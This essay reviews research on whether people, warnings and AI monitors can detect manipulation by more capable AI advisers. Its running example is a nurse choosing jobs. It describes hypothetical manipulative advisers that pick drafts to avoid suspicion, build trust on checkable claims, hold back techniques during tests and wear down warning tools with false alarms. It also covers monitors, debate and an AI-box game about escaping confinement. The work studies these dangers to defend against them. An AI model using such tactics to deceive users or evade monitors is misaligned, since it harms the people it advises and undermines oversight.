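A capable adviser might predict which messages would make Nora suspicious and avoid sending them. Suppose one in five of the persuasive messages it could write would make her suspicious. If it sent 20 of them at random, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of not arousing her suspicion. Now suppose it can identify and discard 90 per cent of the risky messages, but also mistakenly discards 20 per cent of the safe ones. About 3 per cent of the messages it sends would then make her suspicious, and its chance of sending 20 without arousing her suspicion would rise to 54 per cent.

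This assumes that Nora's suspicion depends on things the adviser knows. She might be wary because a recruiter cheated her sister last week. The adviser also has to learn what arouses suspicion, and people who stop trusting a chatbot may close the window without saying why. Language models had some success at predicting belief shifts in the PUPPET conversations, but that doesn't show they can predict when people will notice manipulation.

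A more capable AI can also search through more possible messages. If one draft in a hundred would move Nora to the clinics without looking odd, a salesman who thinks of five drafts has a 5 per cent chance of finding one, while a system that writes 500 has a 99 per cent chance. This assumes that such drafts exist and that the system can recognise them. If it misjudges them, it will often send one that only seems good.

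Searching also leaves a trace. Suppose an honest adviser writes one reply, while a manipulative adviser writes n replies in exactly the same way and sends the one that most favours the clinics. Rank all possible replies from 0 to 1 by how much they favour the clinics. The honest adviser's reply falls below any rank t with probability t. The manipulative adviser's reply does so with probability t^n, because all n drafts have to fall below it. If a judge calls every reply above t manipulative, the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate is

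(1 - t^n) - (1 - t) = t - t^n.

For ten drafts, this difference peaks at 0.70, when t is about 0.77. The best possible judge would therefore be right 85 per cent of the time, rising to 97 per cent for 100 drafts. Choosing from more drafts makes the adviser easier to catch, but only for a judge who can rank replies as the adviser does. Nora doesn't know what the adviser is selecting for, and each reply she sees is one that an honest adviser might have written.

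The adviser could also give Nora reasons she can't check. Suppose it tells her that, judging by five years of regional health budgets, the hospital will probably close her ward within 18 months. She can't redo the analysis, so she judges the claim by the adviser's record. But if a manipulative adviser takes care to be right about everything she can check, it is as likely as an honest one to have a perfect record, so that record shouldn't change her estimate of whether the adviser is manipulative.

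This assumes that Nora will act on advice she can't check, and that nobody she trusts can check it for her. She could refuse, but the more often the adviser has been right, the more she stands to lose by ignoring it. Misleading her this way takes knowledge of hospital budgets rather than of her psychology, so a system could do it without being good at reading people.

### AI against champion debaters

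AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts in short text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

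The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

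| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | How much further the AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

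For the last row, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance.

The AI normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The debaters matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to roughly their speed and length. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. Because this compares averages, it is much weaker evidence of why a particular person changed her mind.

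The AI therefore won mainly by supplying a lot of information, which participants could see on their screens. This is strong evidence about persuasion but little evidence about concealment, since an adviser that wanted to avoid notice might not send 294 words at a time. In this case, the AI also lost influence when it became harder to recognise as an AI. Participants rated the slower AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the fast one.

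Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would have taken a participant 74 minutes. An AI can thus make more claims than people can check, without hiding anything. But since participants could barely detect inaccuracy in general, this doesn't show that they would have been better at catching a weaker model.

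### Are more capable models better at hiding things?

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's studies, with over 80,000 participants. Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026) reports that in one of these studies, a ten-minute conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition from about 21 to 40 per cent. Faisal also describes a test in which a single instruction never to admit to being an AI cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate of disclosure from nearly 90 per cent to under 5. This shows how easily an operator can stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI, but it isn't evidence that models are becoming more skilled, since withholding that fact takes very little skill.

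*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities and concludes from the institute's experiments that AI systems beat humans at deception. This finding is more relevant to concealment than the debating results are. But people already miss more than half of the lies that other people tell them, so fooling them more often than a human liar does is not very hard. Researchers have to compare weaker models with stronger ones to find out whether detection gets harder with capability.

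The few comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, told models to feign ignorance of a subject such as athletes or wars, then trained software to recognise these models from short stories they had written. Larger models were harder to detect, and the software did no better than guessing on any model with more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. However, the stories were unrelated to the hidden subject, so feigning ignorance may not have changed how the models wrote them.

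More capable models may be easier to catch when they tell actual lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four automatic detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When the researchers instructed the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But three of them were much less accurate on models trained to lie, which more closely resemble a system with its own goals. The detectors also used a model's internal workings or written reasoning, neither of which Nora would normally see.

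Models can also leak information unintentionally. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. Claude Opus 4.6, whose word was "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens above the Atlantic. In a test with two alternatives, where chance is 50 per cent, detection accuracy was 78 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company. So the more capable of these two models hid its secret less well. A goal may be easier to hide than a word, though, because telling a model not to mention a lighthouse prompts it to write about related things, whereas a preference for the clinics fits naturally into a conversation about jobs.

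### Training that teaches a model what people miss

A model can become harder to check without becoming better at its task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to earn approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method. They then had people judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems, knowing themselves which were correct.

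After the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were correct no more often. To see whether the wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked only at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, people accepted wrong answers more often after training, by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs, so the share of errors they caught fell by the same amounts.

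Training rewarded the models for whatever the judges approved of, including mistakes the judges didn't notice, without anyone telling the models to mislead. This is the best evidence here that a system can learn what its listeners will overlook, which the prediction argument depends on. The models are now very old, and the judges had only a few minutes for each answer, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems. But the same pressure exists whenever people approve answers they can't fully check, which will happen more often as systems take on harder work.

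### Games with a skill gap

Researchers can't yet test people against a system far beyond human ability, but they can give one player a smaller advantage over another. In an early attempt, the AI-box experiment of 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers were sure that nothing would persuade them, but both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums of money, winning one and losing two.

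Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, so nobody else can examine what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The gatekeepers knew from the start that the AI wanted to get out. The games therefore suggest that knowing someone's objective doesn't always protect people from persuasion, but they don't test whether people can detect a hidden objective. Both players were also human, so the games show at most that someone can lose to an opponent of roughly equal ability.

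In the Deception Chess games on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, three stronger players advised a weak player in a game against a chess program. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make him lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 850 and his advisers about 1550. With that gap, an adviser should score about 98 per cent of the points in games against Alex.

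Alex won, but he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, but never got the chance to betray him that he was waiting for. At one point the liar invented a worry that Alex's queen would get trapped. A chess program later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from what might have been a losing mistake. Everyone was suspicious when the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that would have led to an easily won position.

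In the second game, Max, a newcomer to chess, had advisers rated about 1900. He lost after a liar talked him into capturing a rook, though the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible mistake. Yet Max was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture was lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he identified the other with 90 per cent confidence. He knew better whom to trust than Alex, who won.

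The wider gap seems to have hurt the honest adviser most. Max could follow explanations only a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which a liar could do just as well. But there were only two games, and Max was confused about chess notation and had little time. A longer game might have gone differently.

Experiments between AI systems can cover many more games. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different abilities play several games, including debate and Mafia, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a killer. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They estimated that with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed in about 52 per cent of cases in debate but only 14 per cent in Mafia,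 even with the best chain of intermediate overseers.

The difference is likely because debaters present their arguments openly and have an opponent who can attack them, while a killer in Mafia conceals a fact. If so, the capability gap matters more when detection depends on finding something hidden. But no people took part in the experiments, and a fitted curve may not hold for gaps much larger than those the researchers could test.

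Factors other than general ability also matter. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) scores models separately on lying, catching liars and convincing others of the truth in a four-player version of Mafia, and includes cases where smaller models beat larger ones. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) describes current models playing Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate game of the same kind. The models worked together both to carry out secret schemes and to expose them. If models improve at both, games between them may stay evenly balanced, but people won't get better at catching liars with each new model.

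### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

One reply to the persuasion experiments is that a powerful new form of influence should have had visible effects by now. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's broad persuasive ability, including building relationships and influencing crowds, is between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch adds that people in industries built on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do, and much less than software engineers. Sales firms would probably have noticed if AI could already do most of a salesperson's work better than a salesperson can.

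One good explanation for the gap between experiments and everyday life is that researchers pay participants to keep talking, while a campaign has to win people's attention first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful but not transformative saving. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult.

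The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In their fourth experiment, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a pound, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The eight-week field experiment with covert arguments found very little change in opinion in the first place.

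These are strong reasons to doubt that today's AI can change the views of whole populations at will. They are less reassuring for Nora, because she went to the adviser for help and it only has to influence her until she signs a contract. An official who relies on an AI every day is in a similar position, except that the AI has many more chances to influence each decision.

The lack of visible effects is also weak evidence about whether an AI is concealing its influence. If an AI influenced only a few important decisions, nobody would see it in election results or in how many firms use language models. But the lack of visible effects isn't evidence of successful concealment either, because a world without hidden influence would look the same.

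There may be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded, however capable the AI, but that limit wouldn't make manipulation easier to detect. Suppose no adviser could get more than 70 per cent of nurses to choose the clinics. A more capable adviser might reach 70 per cent with less pressure and fewer false claims, giving readers less to notice.

### When checking is easier than finding

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found themselves. In his chess game, Alex judged each suggested move instead of trying to work out who was lying. He found judging moves much easier than thinking of good ones on his own. He made better moves than he would have made alone, even though two of his three advisers were working against him.

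People can sometimes check what they couldn't have found themselves, and this is the best reason to think a more capable AI won't necessarily be able to manipulate them. Nora may not be able to search hundreds of job adverts, but she can read the contract the adviser finds. If she acts only on claims she can verify, an adviser that knows far more than she does about hospital budgets can't use that knowledge to frighten her.

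However, checking a recommendation is easier than finding one only when the person checking can foresee its consequences. If Nora can foresee three steps and the adviser can foresee ten, the adviser can recommend something that looks good for three steps and goes wrong on the seventh. A strong chess player sets traps for a weaker one in the same way. The adviser can also make more claims than Nora can check, and she may check the wrong ones.

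People who insist on checkable advice also miss some good advice. Alex knew that someone was deceiving him, so he avoided risky-looking moves and passed up the honest adviser's winning sacrifice. This did him little harm because his opponent played badly. As an adviser becomes more capable, a growing share of its best advice may look risky and be hard to verify, so a person who rejects whatever she can't verify would benefit less and less from consulting it.

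### Which findings would still hold for a much more capable system?

Findings about people are more likely to hold for future systems than findings about models, because people will stay much the same. They will still read at the same speed and need time to check a claim, and nothing suggests that they will get better at sensing inaccuracy. Current models leak secrets, and they influence people less when told to hide their influence, but this could change if a system practised concealment over millions of conversations.

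Linch describes superhuman persuasion as being clearly better than the best human persuaders in several important ways, which doesn't require irresistible arguments or anything like hypnosis. No experiment has exposed people to such a system. The chess and Mafia results suggest that detection gets worse as the capability gap widens, but they don't show whether detection eventually levels off or falls to zero.

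An adviser that moves more nurses to the clinics than an honest one would must talk to them differently, however capable it is. That difference is detectable in principle, but a more capable adviser can shift it into patterns that Nora has no way to recognise, so that she does no better than guessing.

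## Do warnings help, and does noticing manipulation protect people?

Researchers have to measure whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they resist it, because either can happen without the other. Nora might recognise the remark about ambitious nurses as a guilt trip but still feel lazy enough because of it to take the job at the clinics. Or she might never suspect the adviser but stay at the hospital because a friend told her to sleep on the decision.

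*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people recognized that an assistant was steering their purchases but often chose the promoted product anyway. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) notes that disclosing an adviser's bias sometimes even makes people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, perhaps because refusing would look like an accusation.

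### A dog that barks at manipulation

AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it with 150 people in the US, who used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media.

The researchers scripted ten manipulative messages into the chatbot's 28 replies. In these messages, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human experiences, raised a topic the user hadn't asked about, or encouraged something harmful. After each one, participants made a choice that the chatbot had tried to influence. They could also flag any message that seemed manipulative.

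The study had five groups of 30 people. One group had no help, two read a briefing about the five tactics beforehand, and two received warnings during the conversation. One of the briefed groups also had to write an example of a manipulative message, and one of the warned groups had to reply to each warning in writing before continuing.

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices that followed the AI |
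|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 80 per cent of participants flagged none of the ten messages. The people who could simply dismiss the warnings followed the chatbot significantly less often than those who had no help, but they didn't flag significantly more messages or report afterwards that the conversation had been more manipulative. None of the other differences from the group without help were statistically significant.

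In the clearest example, people chose between two real hotels, and the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who received dismissible warnings.

The evidence that participants resisted manipulation without recognizing it is weaker than it seems. The dog had already named the suspected tactic, so participants may have seen no point in flagging the message themselves. That doesn't explain why their later ratings didn't rise, but with groups of 30, the study could detect only large differences.

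There were also signs that people could notice a tactic without resisting it. Participants flagged claims of human experience most often, in 14 per cent of cases, but still followed 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged only 4 per cent of flattering messages and followed 77 per cent of the suggestions in them, the highest rate for any tactic. This doesn't prove that the flattery worked, because the compliments came with ordinary travel and work suggestions that people might have accepted anyway.

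### Naming the tactic and the aim

DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues designed, gives users much more information. In their experiment, 488 people in the US asked an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money. The AI had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging them toward high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM.

After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged every reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve. In Nora's case, DISARM would tag the remark about ambitious nurses as emotional pressure and show that the adviser's aim was to get her to choose the clinics.

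Beliefs shifted toward the hidden objective by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the ordinary chat window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78 per cent. Some of the remaining shift may have happened during the first three replies, before the warning appeared.

People who used DISARM also had less trust in the AI's good intentions, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the other group. But many did not push back. About 40 per cent of their messages simply carried on the conversation, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the AI's motives. Those who resisted less tended to shift further toward the objective, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

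### Why did the two interfaces have different results?

The two results are hard to compare directly. DISARM measured changes in belief, while AI Watchdog measured changes in choices, and people would have made many of those choices without any manipulation. The designs also differed in ways that probably matter.

The dog relied on a model to recognise manipulation from the text. On average, it missed about one of the ten scripted messages and gave about four warnings about other messages. DISARM didn't need to recognise manipulation, because Smith and colleagues instructed the manipulative AI to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface showed that plan to the user.

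The researchers had first tried to identify the tactics and aims from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11), so the researchers gave up on this approach.

DISARM also showed people the AI's aim, whereas the dog in AI Watchdog named a suspected tactic and asked them to think again. AI Watchdog's chatbot had no overall aim to reveal, since the flattery and the overpriced hotel served no common purpose. Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's features together, so it is unclear how much revealing the aim contributed.

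If it contributed a lot, we can learn little from the result about an AI with goals of its own, because somebody has to know the AI's aim before an interface can display it. Somebody would first have to discover that Nora's adviser favours the clinics, and they could then just tell her.

### Warnings that don't reveal an aim

A general warning can also help, at least in politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by about half.

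In the second of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the AI would argue for. This made no detectable difference, but it doesn't show that people can protect themselves without knowing an AI's aim, because these participants could easily work it out. The AI argued against the existing view of everyone who had a clear one, so its direction would have been obvious after a message or two. The aim of Nora's adviser could be harder to work out, because it can seem to be weighing up both jobs.

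DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a vague warning had no effect. In their study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

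Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. This had no detectable effect. Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed, which made the AI 23 per cent less persuasive. A third group also read about links between that party and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians. This reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. People in this third group also wrote more and argued more.

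The general warning that worked mentioned manipulation, while the one that failed described a fault that developers were trying to fix. People may be more ready to resist an AI when they are told it has a motive to manipulate them than when they are told it has a defect, though this inference comes from comparing two different studies. Warnings that make the motive clear don't always work either. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people choosing sponsored books.

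DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Republicans that the model leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and both groups became harder to persuade. Evidently, a warning doesn't have to identify a model's real aim to make people resist the model. A manipulative adviser could exploit this by telling Nora that her colleagues want her to stay only because they are short of staff.

### Teaching people the tactics in advance

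Another approach is to train people before they meet a manipulator. Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people to recognise misleading tactics, often by showing them weakened examples.

Inoculation has a mixed record against misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation helped people tell true information from false without making them distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of inoculation games, which found that they made people more sceptical but didn't improve their judgement. In another five studies, training people to recognise emotional manipulation made them better at spotting it, but it improved their judgement of what was true only when the researchers also reminded them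 to think about accuracy.

Guo and colleagues tried a broader kind of training. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and grouped their persuasion tactics into 13 types, such as appeals to fear and to authority. They then tested several briefings on 749 Americans. The fullest briefing taught people the tactics and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Participants rated how believable they found 20 claims, including false ones written by AI.

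The full briefing didn't significantly improve people's judgement overall. On unfamiliar claims, however, it widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, without reducing their belief in the true ones. This is mildly encouraging for Nora, who can't check much of what a more capable adviser tells her, but the briefing would help her less against an adviser that selected true facts and presented them plainly.

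It is also unclear how long the effects of training last or whether they change what people do. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that 35 measured the effects immediately after the training. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes a field study in which inoculation videos on YouTube helped people recognise manipulation techniques, but adds that the few field studies available did not test behaviour such as sharing misinformation.

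Many people may not want the training either. Participants in the *Inoculation hesitancy* studies rated themselves better than the average person at detecting misinformation and saw little need for training.

### Training people on tactics that AI discovers

People who design inoculation have to anticipate the tactics that others will face. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that inoculation often generalises poorly across different kinds of misinformation. Tactics that only a more capable AI would think of are even harder to anticipate.

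The essay *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes using AI to discover manipulation techniques in advance. One AI would be trained in a secure environment to convince people of both true and false statements. A second AI would study the conversations and describe the manipulation techniques in terms people could understand. Researchers could then teach people to recognise the techniques, and repeat the process with each new generation of AI.

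This method has the advantage of starting with whatever changes people's minds. In the policy conversations, Google DeepMind's model was not clearly more influential when it used more manipulative cues, so training people with a standard list of cues might teach them to look for the wrong things.

The main objection is that the AI people eventually use may manipulate them in other ways. The essay acknowledges that different techniques may work in different situations, so it suggests testing in many of them. It also argues that a system in everyday use would be unlikely to invent a technique it hadn't found when researchers were training it to manipulate people. That reply is reasonable if the system has no particular interest in manipulating anyone, but a system with its own goals might hold back its best techniques during the tests.

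Some techniques may also be impossible to explain to people, and others leave nothing to recognise. If the adviser never mentions that Nora's two former colleagues have handed in their notice, nothing in the conversation will remind her of her training. The essay accepts that the method would not work for superintelligent AI. It also warns that the techniques could leak before anyone had defences against them, which would help fraudsters.

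### The cost of suspicion

Nora could protect herself from the adviser by ignoring it entirely, but she would lose all its good advice. A study of warnings should therefore include honest advisers, which the DISARM experiment did not. AI Watchdog's compliance figures cover only the manipulative messages, so they can't show whether the watchdog also put people off good suggestions.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with AI advisers, such as which candidate to hire and which fund to invest in. Two of each person's four advisers had a hidden goal, and the other two were honest. Some participants received private warnings from another AI that was watching for manipulation.

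The warnings cut the share of decisions that went as the manipulative adviser intended from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. When the adviser was honest, the warnings reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, the monitoring AI too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether the warnings do more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. If 20 in 1,000 advisers were manipulative, the warnings would prevent about 7 bad decisions and cause about 84. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warnings do more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful as missing good advice, the threshold falls to about one in 42. These are rough figures from a small study, and some of the decisions counted as bad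 when the adviser was honest were harmless. In one task, people offered the honest adviser specific files instead of access to a whole folder.

Warnings had a similar drawback in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which an AI tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. Without a warning, 34 per cent of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22 per cent of those who read the strongest warning about bias. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* shows that people already tend to be too sceptical of true news, so encouraging general distrust could make their judgement worse.

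Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. AI Watchdog's detector caught about 87 per cent of the scripted manipulative messages but also flagged about 23 per cent of the others. If one message in a hundred were manipulative, it would flag nearly a quarter of all messages, and only about one warning in 27 would be correct. Research on computer security warnings reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues shows that people gradually stop responding to repeated warnings, though changing the warnings' appearance can slow this down. A user might therefore reject good advice at first because of false warnings, and later ignore a correct one.

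Researchers did not train the AI to get round the warnings in any of these experiments. A more capable adviser that could practise on thousands of warned nurses might learn to regain Nora's trust by agreeing that she should be careful and mentioning a drawback of the clinics. It might also learn to set off false alarms with harmless remarks until she switched the dog off.

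## Can other AI systems or a look inside the model detect what people miss?

AI Watchdog's barking dog relied on a second AI model that read the conversation. Nora could use such a model herself, or ask another AI system to argue against her adviser. The company that runs the adviser could also examine the adviser's internal activity, or the reasoning it writes before it answers. These tools might detect manipulation that Nora can't see, but she would have to trust them, usually without being able to check their findings.

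### AI readers

An AI reader is a language model instructed to judge whether one speaker is manipulating another. It reads the same words as Nora, so the same limit applies to what it can learn from them. But it doesn't share Nora's worry about her career, and it can read thousands of other nurses' conversations as well as hers.

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested a method called intent-aware prompting, in which the reader of a conversation first works out what each speaker wants and then decides whether there was manipulation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played both the assistants and the users in eight kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or whether to report misconduct at work. Some assistants had instructions to lead the user to a worse choice.

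The readers almost never accused an honest assistant, but they missed 73 per cent of the manipulative ones. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and set the threshold at 2, the readers missed 20 per cent. They had evidently found something suspicious in many of these conversations, but not enough to answer yes. But a lower threshold usually causes more false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct flags when manipulation is rare.

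Assistants that planned their strategy in advance received lower manipulation scores and met less resistance from the simulated users. This is worse than the PUPPET result, where cue scores were unrelated to belief shifts, because here the more influential assistants appeared less manipulative. No people took part, so this is only weak evidence about how a person would have reacted.

A reader also does worse when it isn't told what kind of manipulation to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) listed ten kinds of "hidden intention", including commercial promotion, false claims of consensus and emotional pressure. They made small models display each kind openly in single replies, and had other models judge the replies. They described the kind of manipulation to the judge in one test, and in another asked only whether the reply was manipulative. The last column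 of the table assumes that one reply in a hundred is manipulative and that the judge isn't told the kind.

| Judge | Missed / false alarms, kind known | Missed / false alarms, kind unknown | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 20% / 19% | 1 in 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 27% / 10% | 1 in 15 |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 52% / 3% | 1 in 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | 2% / 66% | 1 in 68 |

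Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, a much better model, mostly led to fewer false alarms but more misses. Giving the judges all ten descriptions at once helped only partly, and o3 still missed a third of the manipulative replies. The researchers read another judge's reasoning and found that it often rationalized manipulative replies as harmless.

Jiang and colleagues found with their company chat assistants that training a detector on labelled examples helps, but mainly with the kinds of manipulation in the examples. When they left one of four customer situations, such as being short of money, out of the training, the detectors ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary sales pitch 73 per cent of the time in that situation. Detectors trained on the same number of examples from all four did so 84 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also suggest making companies register hidden commercial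 goals, as a simpler remedy. Anyone could then look up whether Nora's adviser earns a referral fee, but the register wouldn't include a goal that no company had chosen.

Nora also needs a reason to trust the reader. If it is another copy of her adviser, it may have the same goal, and if one company runs both, the same instructions may shape both. A model from a different developer would be safer, but it might be less capable than the adviser. That would matter little for spotting guilt trips, but the reader could miss manipulation in an analysis of hospital budgets that it can't follow.

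### Why lying might be harder than exposing a lie

Debate is meant to make up for the reader's lack of ability. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Suppose the adviser tells Nora that the hospital will probably close her ward, and supports this with a 1,024-step calculation that starts from published budgets. She can't check all of it. A second AI starts from the same budgets and gets a different result. Nora asks both for their figure at step 512. If the figures differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and if they match, it began in the second. Each question like this halves the part in dispute, so after ten questions only one step is left. That step might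 depend on whether a certain grant ends next year, which she can look up.

The main reason to think a lie is harder to defend than to expose is that the adviser has to defend every step of its argument, while its opponent needs to find only one false step. Debate could also help with statements that are true but selective, because an opponent arguing for the hospital has a strong reason to mention that Nora's two former colleagues have handed in their notice at the clinics.

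The argument assumes that the opponent can find the flaw, tries to win and is not secretly cooperating with the adviser. It also assumes that Nora will recognise the flaw when she sees it, and that the question breaks down into steps she can check. That last assumption is plausible for a budget, but much less so for whether she would be happy two hundred miles from home. Some long arguments may also contain a mistake that neither system can find.

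*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees for such exchanges in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a false claim passes a check 30 per cent of the time, and Nora's mistakes make a true claim fail 5 per cent of the time. If she requires a claim to pass five independent checks, about 0.2 per cent of false claims get through, but she also rejects 23 per cent of true ones. With a much more capable adviser, she wouldn't know how often false claims pass a check, and it might be far more than 30 per cent of the time.

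### Debates with human judges

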